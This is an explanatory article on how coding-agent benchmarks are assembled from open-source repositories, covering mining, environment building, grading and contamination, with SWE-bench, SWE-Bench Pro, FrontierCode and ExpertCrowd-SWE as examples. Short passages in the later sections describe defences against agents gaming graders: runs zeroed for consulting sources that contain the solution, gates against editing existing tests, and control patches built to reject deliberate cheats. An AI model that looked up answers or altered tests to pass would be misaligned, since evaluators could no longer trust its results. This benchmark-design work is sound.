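# How benchmark builders choose coding-agent tasks from open-source repositories: complexity, diversity and contamination

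## What a repository task is and what a good set of tasks must do

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit code and run commands without step-by-step human direction. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common method of scoring. Many of the best-known coding benchmarks draw their tasks from open-source software, whose code anyone may read. The benchmark builder finds a change that programmers made to a public project, restores the project to its state just before that change, and has the agent attempt the same job. The score depends on both the agent and the changes the builder picked.

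Benchmark builders make tasks from the ordinary records of software development. A project keeps its files and their history of changes in a repository. Someone who finds a bug or wants a feature files a public report called an issue. Someone with a fix proposes it as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, reviews the pull request and may merge it. A good pull request also contains new tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the project and compare the result with the expected one. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into tasks in which the issue states the problem, the merged code is a reference solution, and the tests check the agent's answer.

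The agent receives the text of the issue and the code at the base commit, the version of the repository just before the pull request. It produces a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The reference solution, or gold patch, is the code from the pull request without its tests. A task like this is called a mined task because a builder assembles it from a change already in a project's public history. A task is authored if a person writes the request, the solution or the grader for the benchmark.

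Old code often fails to run on a new machine because it needs particular versions of the programming language and other packages. Builders therefore supply a container, a sealed environment with the code and its dependencies, in which the agent works and the tests run. For *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had engineers write the build instructions for each container by hand and refine them until the project and its tests ran. They then ran the tests on the reference solution several times and dropped any task that did not pass every time. A faulty container can make the agent fail a task whatever code it writes. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-bench Verified* because they do not run reliably on its machines, in some cases because a test needs network access. OpenAI used 477 of the tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so scores reported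 for the same benchmark can come from slightly different sets of tasks.

The model also needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its context (the text it can see). *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes the scaffold from the evaluation harness, which prepares the tasks, launches the agents and checks the outcomes. A score reflects both the model and the scaffold, and changing the scaffold can change the score greatly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-task subset called SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

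### One task from start to finish

The task django__django-11099 is small enough to describe in full. Its label gives the project's owner and name, then the number of the pull request that solved it. Django is a Python framework for building websites, and part of it manages user accounts. Robert Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that ends a line of text. Two validators, one for names in ASCII characters and one for names in any script, checked usernames against the same pattern, `^[\w.@+-]+$`.

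The square brackets permit letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks. The plus sign after them allows one or more of these characters, and `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the text. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end, so the pattern accepts "joe" followed by a newline. Grosse proposed replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z`.

While preparing the fix, a contributor confirmed that `^` already kept out a newline at the front, and restored it. The merged change, which appears in full in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), therefore alters only the end marker, on two lines of one file:

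```
before:  ^[\w.@+-]+$
after:   ^[\w.@+-]+\Z
```

An agent attempting this task receives Grosse's report and the Django code from before the fix. A competent agent finds the two validators, edits two lines, perhaps writes a small script to try a bad username, and stops. It does not see the tests that determine whether its fix passes, but it hardly needs them here because Grosse's report already contains a working pattern.

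Django's tests give each of these validators a list of good names and a list of bad ones, and expect an error for each bad one. The Linux distribution Debian archives a copy of the test file, *test_validators.py*, for successive Django releases. In the copy for Django 1.11, the bad names include "o'connell" and "jean marc", with a space, but none ends in a newline. The copy for Django 4.2, which includes the fix, adds a name ending in a newline to each list of bad names. A test with that name fails at the base commit, because the validator accepts the name, and passes with the reference solution. It is therefore a fail-to-pass test, and it shows that the bug is gone.

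The same file also tests password rules. One test expects Django to reject "godzilla" as too common a password. This test is unrelated to newlines and passes both before and after the fix. Such pass-to-pass tests catch an agent that breaks working code while fixing the bug. If the agent left a syntax error in the validators' file, the password tests would fail too, because the test file loads that code before running any tests.

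When the agent finishes, the harness resets the repository to the base commit, adds the tests from the pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. Jimenez and colleagues count a task as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the results counts as a failure, and a patch that the harness cannot apply scores zero. An agent that used Grosse's pattern, with `\A` at the front, should still get the point, because the two patterns behave identically here. An agent that corrected only the ASCII validator would get nothing, because there is no partial credit.

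The score for the whole benchmark is the resolve rate, the share of tasks that the agent resolves. If there are $M$ tasks, and $s_j$ is 1 when the agent resolves task $j$ and 0 when it does not, the rate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j.$$

An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) defines the true score using the expected value of each $s_j$, which a single run only estimates. Repeated runs give a better estimate but are expensive. One attempt at one task routinely uses hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and a full pass over a benchmark can cost more than $2,000.

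"Resolved" also means only that the benchmark accepted the run, as Shayanfar and colleagues point out. It does not establish that the tests covered all the relevant behaviour or that a maintainer would merge the patch. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review agents' patches that had passed the tests, and found that many would not be merged.

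### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

Before SWE-bench, the usual coding tests were collections such as HumanEval, mostly self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve. Jimenez and colleagues wanted problems that involve finding the right place in a large codebase. To build SWE-bench, they filtered the pull requests of 12 popular Python projects down to 2,294 tasks. On average, an issue is 195 words long, its repository has about 438,000 lines of code, and the reference solution changes 32.8 lines. The best model in their main comparison, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A simple search program chose which files to show the model, which had no agent scaffold.

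By August 2024 the leading agents had reached 20%, and OpenAI suspected that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. One task came from an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The person who filed it had noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether something was missing. The hidden test required the function to raise a deprecation warning with the exact wording that contributors had settled on in the pull request. Agents never see the pull request, so hardly any could pass, however well they understood the code.

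OpenAI and the original SWE-bench team responded with SWE-bench Verified. They hired 93 developers with Python experience to examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers labelling each task independently. Each developer graded two faults from 0 to 3: a vague issue, and tests that would reject valid solutions. The team removed a task if any of its three developers graded either fault 2 or higher or flagged another serious problem. Developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vagueness and 61.1% for unfair tests, and 68.3% were removed overall. OpenAI conceded that a rule this strict probably removed some sound tasks.

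That left roughly 540, from which OpenAI chose 500. It included as many as possible of the tasks that the developers estimated would take a programmer over an hour, then filled the remaining places at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 are that long, while 196 should take under 15 minutes. With the best open scaffold, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, against 16% on the old one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected when impossible tasks are removed, so an easier mix of tasks could explain only part of the rise.

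SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure for new models. The best score rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it, after an audit of its tests and evidence that models had seen some of its solutions.

### Complexity, diversity and low contamination risk

SWE-bench Verified had problems even after careful screening, partly because making each task fair is not enough. The set as a whole must meet three requirements.

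The tasks must be complex enough to distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones. A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score so close to the achievable maximum that their results no longer separate them, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified as saturated. This may be because many of its tasks need only small changes. The username task takes a two-line change, and Deng and colleagues count 161 tasks among the 500 that need no more than that.

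The set must be diverse enough for the results to apply to other software. Every task in SWE-bench is in Python, and 850 of the 2,294 tasks (37%) come from Django. An agent that is good at Django has a large advantage, and its total score does not show how well it would do on a phone app or a database written in another language.

The tasks must also carry a low risk of contamination, which is a model's exposure, before the test, to a task, its solution or closely related material. Builders try to avoid it by taking changes made after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. They can also keep some tasks in a held-out split, which they do not publish. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of authored tasks, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private.

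Each demand is manageable alone, but measures that help with one tend to hurt another, as the choice of project shows. Jimenez and colleagues chose heavily downloaded packages because popular projects tend to have better maintenance, clearer rules for contributors and more thorough tests, which a benchmark needs to grade solutions. But Deng and colleagues observe that widely used open-source code is also a prime candidate for the web-crawled text on which companies train their models. Django publishes the corrected username pattern in the source code that accompanies its documentation, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite the fix from little more than the task's label. Choosing obscure projects instead lowers the risk that a model has memorized the fix, but raises the risk that the tests are inadequate.

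Tasks that require large changes are harder to grade fairly. Deng and colleagues wanted SWE-Bench Pro to be harder than SWE-bench Verified, so they excluded small edits, and the reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. A change of that size leaves many choices to the programmer, such as what to call a new function, and a solution that makes those choices differently will often fail tests written for the original. The team therefore had people add a list of requirements to each task and, where needed, the exact names that the tests use. This makes the grading fairer, but it also removes part of the original job, because the agent no longer has to work out what the request meant. The additions did not eliminate the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026 after estimating that about 30%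 of the tasks were broken.

The newest tasks are the least likely to appear in a model's training data, but they are scarce. Jimenez and colleagues expected a steady supply of new issues to keep their benchmark ahead of that data, but their figures suggest the supply is small. They collected 93,139 pull requests from years of work on 12 projects, and about one in 40 became a task. The web framework Flask contributed 11 tasks from 2,434 pull requests. Screening for fairness and difficulty reduces the number further. If the 45 long tasks in SWE-bench Verified were the only suitable ones among the 1,699 examined, the full set of 2,294 tasks would yield about 60 at the same rate. A builder who accepts only changes from the few months since the latest training cutoff would find a small fraction of that number, unless they search many more projects.

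A small set also gives an imprecise score. If an agent resolves half of $M$ independent tasks, the standard error of its resolve rate is $\sqrt{0.25/M}$, or about 2 percentage points with 500 tasks and 7 with 50. Running two agents on the same tasks removes some of this noise from the comparison, but often not enough to tell close agents apart. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues report that only 4.1 points separate the best model they tested (43.6%) from the fourth best (39.5%).

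## Mining tasks from a project's history

Researchers mined bugs from project histories before they had language models to test. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes Defects4J, a collection of more than 800 real bugs from open-source Java libraries that became a standard benchmark for automatic repair programs. Those programs get the tests that expose each bug, whereas an agent working on SWE-bench gets the issue, which is closer to what a developer has when a bug report arrives.

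Jimenez and colleagues filtered their 93,139 pull requests in two rounds. First they used only the projects' records, keeping the 11,407 merged pull requests (12%) that closed an issue and changed a test file. Then they ran the code, and 2,294 of these candidates (20%) gave usable results.

Later builders follow much the same steps on a larger scale. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), from the cloud company Nebius, automated the whole process for Python projects. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 20 languages, mainly to supply tasks for training agents. Every step removes some kinds of software work more than others, usually without the builders intending it.

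### Choosing the projects

Jimenez and colleagues started from the 100 most downloaded Python packages in August 2023 and checked that their licences allowed free use. Download counts favour code that other programmers build on, and all 12 projects in SWE-bench are libraries, frameworks or programming tools. Developers rarely publish finished applications, such as photo organisers or online shops, as Python packages, so the starting list left out that kind of software before any filtering.

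The thresholds in SWE-rebench V2 are meant more to limit the work of building environments, since each project needs its own. For Python, Java and Go, Badertdinov and colleagues require at least 15 closed issues and 25 stars, which are bookmarks from users of the code-hosting site GitHub. About 20% of the repositories pass, but they hold roughly 80% of the potential tasks. For rarer languages, the team requires only 10 stars and one closed issue, because the stricter rule would discard most of an already small pool.

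Popularity can also count against a project. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tests code review, so it needed projects whose maintainers seriously discuss changes. Kumar scores each repository out of 100: up to 30 points for substantive human review comments, 25 for recent merges, 20 for tests, 15 for the volume of pull requests, and 10 for a low star count. Repositories that score below 60 are excluded. The penalty for stars is small enough that a well-known project with lively reviews can still qualify, but the rule also includes active projects that a download ranking would miss.

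Benchmark builders also select projects by licence. SWE-rebench accepts only permissive licences, which let anyone reuse the code with few conditions. Deng and colleagues built the public part of SWE-Bench Pro from projects with copyleft licences, which require derived software to stay open, hoping that model developers avoid training on such code. Hardly any project could meet both requirements.

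### Finding usable pull requests

Jimenez and colleagues match pull requests with issues by scanning each pull request's title, description and commit messages for phrases such as "fixes #24". They count a pull request as changing tests if it edits a file whose path contains a word like "test". They then separate the test files from the reference solution.

The split can go wrong because, according to Badertdinov and colleagues, SWE-bench compares the base commit with the version after the merge, which can include other people's work added to the project in the meantime. One task from the algebra package SymPy therefore had tests for unrelated features, and SWE-bench Verified does not include it. SWE-rebench compares the base commit with the last commit on the contributor's own branch where that branch still exists.

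SWE-bench's published counts combine the issue and test requirements. The counts for SWE-rebench V2 separate them:

| Stage | Pull requests left | Share of previous stage | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All collected | 29,511,758 | | 145,306 |
| Changes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% | 101,958 |
| Also closes an issue | 805,598 | 9% | 50,797 |
| Project passes the thresholds | 583,809 | 72% | 21,692 |
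| Builds and has a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7% | 4,006 |
| Issue text is clear | 33,049 | 80% | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% | 3,617 |

The Nebius team turned about one pull request in 920 into a task, compared with one in 40 for SWE-bench. But SWE-bench started with a dozen well-maintained projects, while the Nebius team started with a large part of GitHub.

The test requirement removes 71% of the pull requests. It excludes nearly all of those from projects with few tests, and nearly all of those for work that programmers seldom test automatically, such as documentation, configuration and visual design. Some languages also let programmers put tests in the same file as the code, and a rule based on file names treats a pull request as having no new tests if its only new tests are there.

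The issue requirement then removes 91% of what is left. Maintainers who spot a bug in their own project can fix it without filing a report, and a team may plan a large feature in a meeting or a chat. An issue-based benchmark excludes all of that work. It also excludes a change that closed an issue if its author forgot to write the phrase that the script looks for.

To recover some of these changes, the Nebius team (Badertdinov and colleagues) released more than 120,000 additional tasks that have no issue. A language model writes the request for each task from the pull request's description and code, so the request may reveal part of the solution. The team tried the method on 509 pull requests from SWE-Bench Pro and used another model to compare the generated requests with human-written descriptions. In 23% of cases the generated text contained implementation details that the human version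 did not, and in 2.4% it explicitly revealed the solution. The team offers these tasks as lower-confidence training material.

Benchmarks also leave out long discussions. SWE-bench's problem statement consists of the issue's title and text, plus any comments written before the first commit of the pull request. This cut-off hides discussion of the solution from the agent, but it also hides later decisions that the tests may still check. The scikit-learn task with the exact warning message failed in this way. The first SWE-rebench benchmark set, 294 tasks chosen from the larger collection, has stricter limits. It excludes issues over 1,000 words and solutions that touch more than three files or exceed 500 words. The full collection also leaves out any pull request that closes several issues at once. These rules make tasks easier to specify and check, but they exclude the complicated problems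 that a team argues over for weeks.

### Running the tests before and after the fix

The environment must match the age of the code. Jimenez and colleagues built one for each release version of a project, because building one for each task would have taken too much manual work and a single one for the whole project would have failed on older code. For each version, they looked at the most recent task and read the project's instructions for users and contributors to work out which Python version, packages and installation command were needed.

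Next, for each candidate, they restored the base commit, installed the project, added the tests from the pull request and ran them. Then they applied the reference solution and ran the same tests again. They dropped any candidate that failed at any step, which removed about half. They then compared the two sets of results and kept only tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test and no sign of a naming problem, which removed more than half of the remainder.

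Some tests call a function that the pull request itself introduced. At the base commit, these tests fail with an `ImportError` or `AttributeError` because the name does not exist yet. Filtering out such tasks is fair to the agent, which cannot guess the name, but it removes many new features and leaves the benchmark with a larger share of repairs to existing code. The filter also misses some of these tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that SWE-bench runs some projects' tests with shortened error messages, which can hide both errors.

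Projects fare very differently in this process, as a selection of the 12 shows:

| Project | Pull requests | Candidates | Tasks | Tasks per 100 pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 | 5.0 |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 | 3.2 |
| Requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 | 1.9 |
| scikit-learn | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 | 1.5 |
| Matplotlib | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 | 1.1 |
| Astropy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 | 1.0 |
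| All 12 | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 | 2.5 |

Django supplied 18% of the pull requests but 37% of the final tasks. Matplotlib, a plotting library, and Astropy, an astronomy library, together supplied 28% of the pull requests but 12% of the tasks. Django's share grew unintentionally, because its pull requests more often passed both the filters that ran the code and those that didn't. Matplotlib and Astropy contain compiled code that is harder to install years later, which may explain part of their losses.

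Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests once before and once after the fix. A single run cannot reveal a flaky test, one that passes or fails by chance. SWE-rebench V2 runs each candidate three times and drops it if any result changes, which removed 970 tasks, or 3%. This catches only the worst cases, because a test that fails at random once in 20 runs has an 86% chance of passing all three. The filter also probably removes a larger share of tasks from programs that depend on timing, networks or random numbers, since their tests vary most from run to run.

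### Letting a model build the environments

Building environments by hand limited SWE-bench to a dozen projects. For SWE-rebench, the Nebius team began with about 450,000 pull requests that were linked to issues, from more than 30,000 repositories, and had 153,400 candidates after filtering. Nobody could write installation instructions for all of those, so a language model does it in three steps:

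1. The model looks at the list of files in the repository and picks out those likely to explain installation, such as the README or `setup.py`.
2. It reads them and writes a recipe in a fixed format, with the Python version, the packages to install and the command that runs the tests.
3. If installation or testing fails, it reads the error messages and revises the recipe.

In one published example, the project supports Python 3.6 to 3.10, and the model chooses 3.9 as a safe middle. It also adds the test program pytest, which the project needs but does not list as a dependency. The pipeline tries up to three recipes. When one succeeds, the pipeline records the exact version of every installed package so that later releases do not break the task.

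This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. Badertdinov and colleagues also tried the method on 18 SWE-bench tasks for which people had already built environments. It succeeded on 6 with one recipe, 8 with three and 9 with ten. Some failures came from reading the test results rather than from installation, especially in projects such as Django that have their own way of running tests. The final collection has 21,336 tasks, 14% of the candidates, from 3,468 repositories.

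SWE-rebench V2 uses an agent instead of the fixed sequence. The agent explores the repository, tries commands, sees what breaks and tries again. On 103 tasks with known good environments, the best version of the agent reproduced the correct fail-to-pass tests 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten. A fixed sequence did so 12% and 16% of the time, so repeated attempts evidently help an agent much more than a script. For the full run, however, the team allowed one attempt per repository to save money, and the agent succeeded on only around 20% of repositories.

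That attempt uses the newest task from each repository, and the same instructions are reused for the repository's other tasks, although the collection spans 2014 to 2025. Older code that needs older packages will often fail, so the method probably favours recent changes. The team expects that further attempts, and attempts at different points in a project's history, would recover more tasks.

*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, reports a higher success rate, 78%, for agents that build repositories in nine languages on Linux and Windows. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because RepoLaunch treats each task separately, uses a stronger model and counts a build as successful if most of the tests pass, while the 103-task trial at Nebius required an exact match. Still, the newest models seem to have made this step much easier. With Claude Sonnet 5, RepoLaunch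 built 90.8% of a set of 152 tasks from existing benchmarks.

Once most projects build, the lack of suitable tests rules out more tasks than build failures do. Li and colleagues took 8,100 issues with pull requests in languages other than Python. A model judged 41% of the descriptions reliable. The project built for 81% of those issues, and 90% of the builds gave test results that a program could read. Only 45% of these had a fail-to-pass test, which left 1,077 tasks. Of the tasks that people had already validated for other benchmarks, 91.5% passed the same check, so Li and colleagues conclude that most of the missing tests never existed.

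Some software can't be turned into tasks, however good the model is. Li and colleagues stop any command after 30 minutes, and running out of time or memory is one of their main causes of failure. SWE-rebench V2 covers only projects that run in a single container, which excludes systems that need several services, an external database or a message queue. Projects that require private packages or login details also fail, as do tests that need a graphics processor or an attached device, unless the builder supplies one. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its pipeline for making training tasks also excludes repositories without a reproducible environment.

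### What automation gains and what it costs

Building environments automatically saves a lot. The model calls for all 21,692 repositories in SWE-rebench V2 cost about $1,900, or 6 cents per finished task. Testing the candidates also took 26,400 hours of computing, and the finished containers take up 26 terabytes. RepoLaunch costs about $1.70 per attempt. Li and colleagues got their 1,077 tasks from 431 repositories, while an earlier multilingual benchmark with manually built environments has 300 tasks from 41 repositories.

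Mining also gives the builder a request, a solution and a grader, which are hard to invent. Someone ran into a problem and reported it, someone else solved it, and maintainers accepted the solution along with tests for it, so the builder doesn't have to guess what programmers need. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this way of building tasks central to SWE-bench's realism.

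The people who wrote a project's issues and tests weren't writing for a benchmark, so the tests may not match the request, and large datasets have too many tasks for anyone to check each one by hand. The Nebius team tried to automate the check by training a model on the human labels from SWE-bench Verified. The model classified issues as clear or vague with 79% accuracy, slightly worse than the 80% it would have scored by calling every issue clear. It found only 20% of the vague issues and 42% of the faulty tests. It was more useful for estimating difficulty, with 81% accuracy against 76% for always guessing "under an hour".

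SWE-rebench V2 keeps a task only if three models all judge its issue description adequate. A later check suggests that flawed tasks still get through. A model labeled tasks as clean or flawed, for example because a test expects a name the description doesn't give, and the team compared results on 60 tasks of similar size and language. Given three attempts, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the clean tasks and 4% of the flawed ones, while GLM-4.7 solved 34% and 6%. A builder who picked the lowest-scoring tasks from such a collection would therefore get many broken ones.

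For this reason, the test set is far smaller than the training set. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) listed 860 curated Python tasks in June 2026, about 4% as many as the original collection. Li and colleagues concede that automatic screening may introduce its own bias, but say that no better solution exists yet.

### SWE-Bench Pro: commits and rewritten requests

Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI brought people back into the process and stopped requiring a linked issue. Instead of pull requests, they collect pairs of consecutive commits, which are saved sets of changes. The older commit is the starting point, and the newer one contains the solution and its tests. According to Scale Labs, the company's research site, a pair is kept only if it fixes a bug or adds a feature, at least one new test goes from failing to passing, and other tests confirm that unrelated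 features still work.

This method can draw on work that nobody reported as an issue, and it also suits the private code bought from startups that makes up part of the benchmark. However, it has its own bias toward projects that save each finished change as one commit. Such projects yield many good pairs, while a feature that grew over 30 small commits does not fit into any one pair.

Once the hand-built environments work, people read every fail-to-pass test. They remove a test if it is irrelevant to the task or checks more than the description asks for. If no test survives, they drop the task.

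Commit messages are often too short or disorganised to serve as instructions, so people also write a task description, drawing on the commits, the pull request and any issue. The problem statement is written like an issue and follows the project's own template. The added requirements describe the behaviour that the tests check, but not how to implement it. An interface section lists any new functions or classes with their inputs and locations.

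One published example comes from Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every book. The task in the problem statement is to use Google Books as a fallback source when Amazon has no information on a title. An agent could do this in many ways, so the requirements are more specific. A function named `stage_from_google_books` must fetch the data, and if Google returns several matches for one book number, the program must log a warning and skip the book. A SWE-bench filter would probably have rejected this task because of the new function name, but this benchmark keeps it because the agent knows the name in advance.

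The added requirements and interface raise scores substantially. In a trial limited to 50 steps and $2 per task, GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of tasks with the full description and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to tests rejecting valid solutions. That is surely part of it, but the requirements also make the tasks easier. The trial removed the requirements and interface together, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from unfair grading and how much from harder tasks.

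The solution and tests for a SWE-Bench Pro task come from a project's history, but someone wrote the request specifically for the benchmark, so the task is partly mined and partly authored.

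## Writing new tasks on top of existing repositories

Some builders go further than SWE-Bench Pro by writing the solution and the grader as well as the request, or by altering a project's code to create a task that matches no single past change. They still start from a real repository, because a large working codebase is much harder to invent than a task within it.

### Maintainers as authors

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks for projects they maintain. The first version of the resulting benchmark, FrontierCode, has 150 tasks from 36 repositories (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Each task took over 40 hours, so the full set took more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

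A maintainer starts from a chain of related pull requests or from a freeform request. The agent gets a short description, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the project's rules for tests, formatting and style. The maintainer also prepares a rubric of weighted criteria that describe a change they would merge.

Some criteria are checked by running hidden tests or the project's own build and formatting commands. Others limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. One check runs the agent's new tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. For readability and style, a language model compares the patch with a written standard. A model also edits the hidden tests to fit the agent's code before they run when valid solutions could differ in details such as a function's name. This keeps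 valid solutions from failing over such details, but a model that changes the tests too much could also let a wrong solution pass.

Each criterion is either a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets.

Before a task enters the set, its author tries to pass it with a wrong or unfinished solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and loosens the rubric if that solution fails. Devin searches for further loopholes. The author then writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread out between 0 and 100%. A Cognition researcher also reviews the task.

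The published example comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to standard error with the prefix "warning:", and then use it for every warning in the codebase. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to standard error. Users would see the same output, but the patch fails because the maintainer required the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING()` before merging. Lu and colleagues defend this requirement because a later change to the function could send the two parts of a message to different places. That is a sensible review comment, but another maintainer might have merged the patch anyway, or fixed the lines without sending it back.

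Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps the method but draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Cognition also puts more weight on thoroughness, by which it means unstated requirements that an agent should infer from the request and the code. For example, if a request reports a bug in one place and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

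In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Some of these differences may only reflect a change in the task, but reviewers often found edge cases that the merged code had missed. One of Cognition's auditing agents found a security vulnerability in a merged solution that a mined task would have used as its reference. Cognition reported the vulnerability to the maintainers.

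The figure also implies that many FrontierCode tasks have a public counterpart, which an agent with internet access could look up. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition gives a score of zero to any run it flags for consulting sources that contain the solution.

### Experts and unpublished changes

Toptal, a company that supplies freelance engineers, set stricter rules on originality for *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. Tasks cannot be based on bugs that someone has already fixed publicly, and task writers must keep their solutions unpublished. They write tasks for codebases they know well. The 100 tasks cover 87 projects and 11 languages. The median request is 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

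An author can find a task in four ways:

- propose a change to a public project, based on one they have shipped or wished for;
- take an open issue that nobody has resolved, and write the solution;
- copy a public project, add unpublished code to it, and set a task that involves this code;
- use a codebase that they own.

Of the tasks, 98 ask for new changes to unmodified public projects. Another uses the database library SQLAlchemy with about 250 lines of code added on top, and one uses a payments system that the task's author owns.

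The author first submits a draft with the exact base commit, the request and a grading plan, which a reviewer must approve before the author builds anything. The author then prepares the environment, solution and grader, and runs Claude Opus 5 on the task five times. If all five runs score zero, the author has to investigate, because a broken grader would also produce zeros. Authors may use AI to set up the environment, but not to come up with the task or solve it. Toptal rejected four submissions because nobody had tested the reference solution, and another because the task was impossible.

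*ExpertCrowd-SWE* allows a task to be difficult because the agent must combine information from several modules, balance conflicting goals, find the project's unwritten conventions, or make an early decision that affects later steps. It rules out tasks that depend on facts found nowhere in the repository, or that accept only one implementation without a hint in the request. It also rules out tasks that leave the answer in a single file or let the agent read the grader or the solution. It encourages task writers to combine two kinds of work, such as speeding up a function while preserving its error handling, because tasks with only one kind tend to be too easy.

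The `LOG_WARNING()` blocker may conflict with the rule against requiring a single unannounced implementation. The request required the function in every warning but did not specify how to handle multi-line warnings.

The grader checks mostly observable behaviour and gives partial credit. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1. The agent earns a score $c_i$ between 0 and 1 on each. Some criteria are blockers, which limit the total to a cap $\kappa$ if the agent fails them. A task may also have gates, which are conditions without any weight, such as leaving the project's existing tests alone. The score $r$ for a run is

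$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any gate fails}\\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if the gates pass but a blocker fails}\\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a task has four criteria with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An agent meets the first two fully, earns half credit on the third and fails the fourth, for a sum of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. If the fourth criterion is ordinary, the run scores 0.8. If it is a blocker with a cap of 0.6, the run scores 0.6. If the agent also edited the existing tests and the task has a gate against that, the run scores 0. Under FrontierCode's rules, failing the blocker alone would reduce the score to 0.

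Blockers lowered the scores of 7.8% of runs in the published evaluation, and gates reduced the scores of another 2.3% to zero. Only 14 tasks have gates, but they can greatly change the results on those tasks. On a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a program that manages queues of work, every run by Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model, averaged 75.6%.

Toptal tests the graders as well. A task's environment builds only if the reference solution scores exactly 1 and both the untouched code and a change that only adds comments score 0. Some tasks also come with control patches, solutions whose correct verdict the author already knows. The grader must accept a different valid solution in 35 tasks, reject a deliberate cheat in 30 and give a low score to a lazy attempt in 42. In 65 tasks, no control patch checks whether the grader accepts a different valid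 solution.

### Removing code that works

Creating a task by deleting part of a working project takes much less expert time than writing a new task. The deleted code is a reference solution that is known to run, and the project's existing tests fail without it.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBench*, automated this for 24 Python projects. Their program creates a task as follows:

1. It picks a test file for the feature to be removed, and five other test files at random.
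2. It runs all six and records which functions call which.
3. A language model identifies the functions that the chosen file is meant to test. The program follows the recorded calls from there, and marks each function it reaches unless the other five files also used it.
4. It deletes the marked functions and checks that the chosen tests now fail while the other five files still pass. It then restores the code and checks that everything passes.

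A person spends about three minutes per project on installation commands, and the rest is automatic. This produced 3,825 environments. Zhou and colleagues kept 200 tasks for the benchmark, each with more than 100 lines to write, at least 10 fail-to-pass tests and a test file first committed after May 2022. A feature often grows over several pull requests, so mining them would have split up or missed many of these tasks.

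The check in step 4 relies on five test files to represent the rest of the project, so it would miss the damage if a deleted function also served a feature that none of those files uses.

The agent also has less to design than a programmer who adds a new feature. The request specifies the name, inputs and outputs of each function that the tests call, and in most tasks the rest of the project is already written to work with the finished feature. Shayanfar and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's successful patches were smaller than the reference solutions on FeatureBench but larger on FeatBench, which consists of mined changes to existing functions. Both benchmarks supposedly test feature development, but they contain quite different work.

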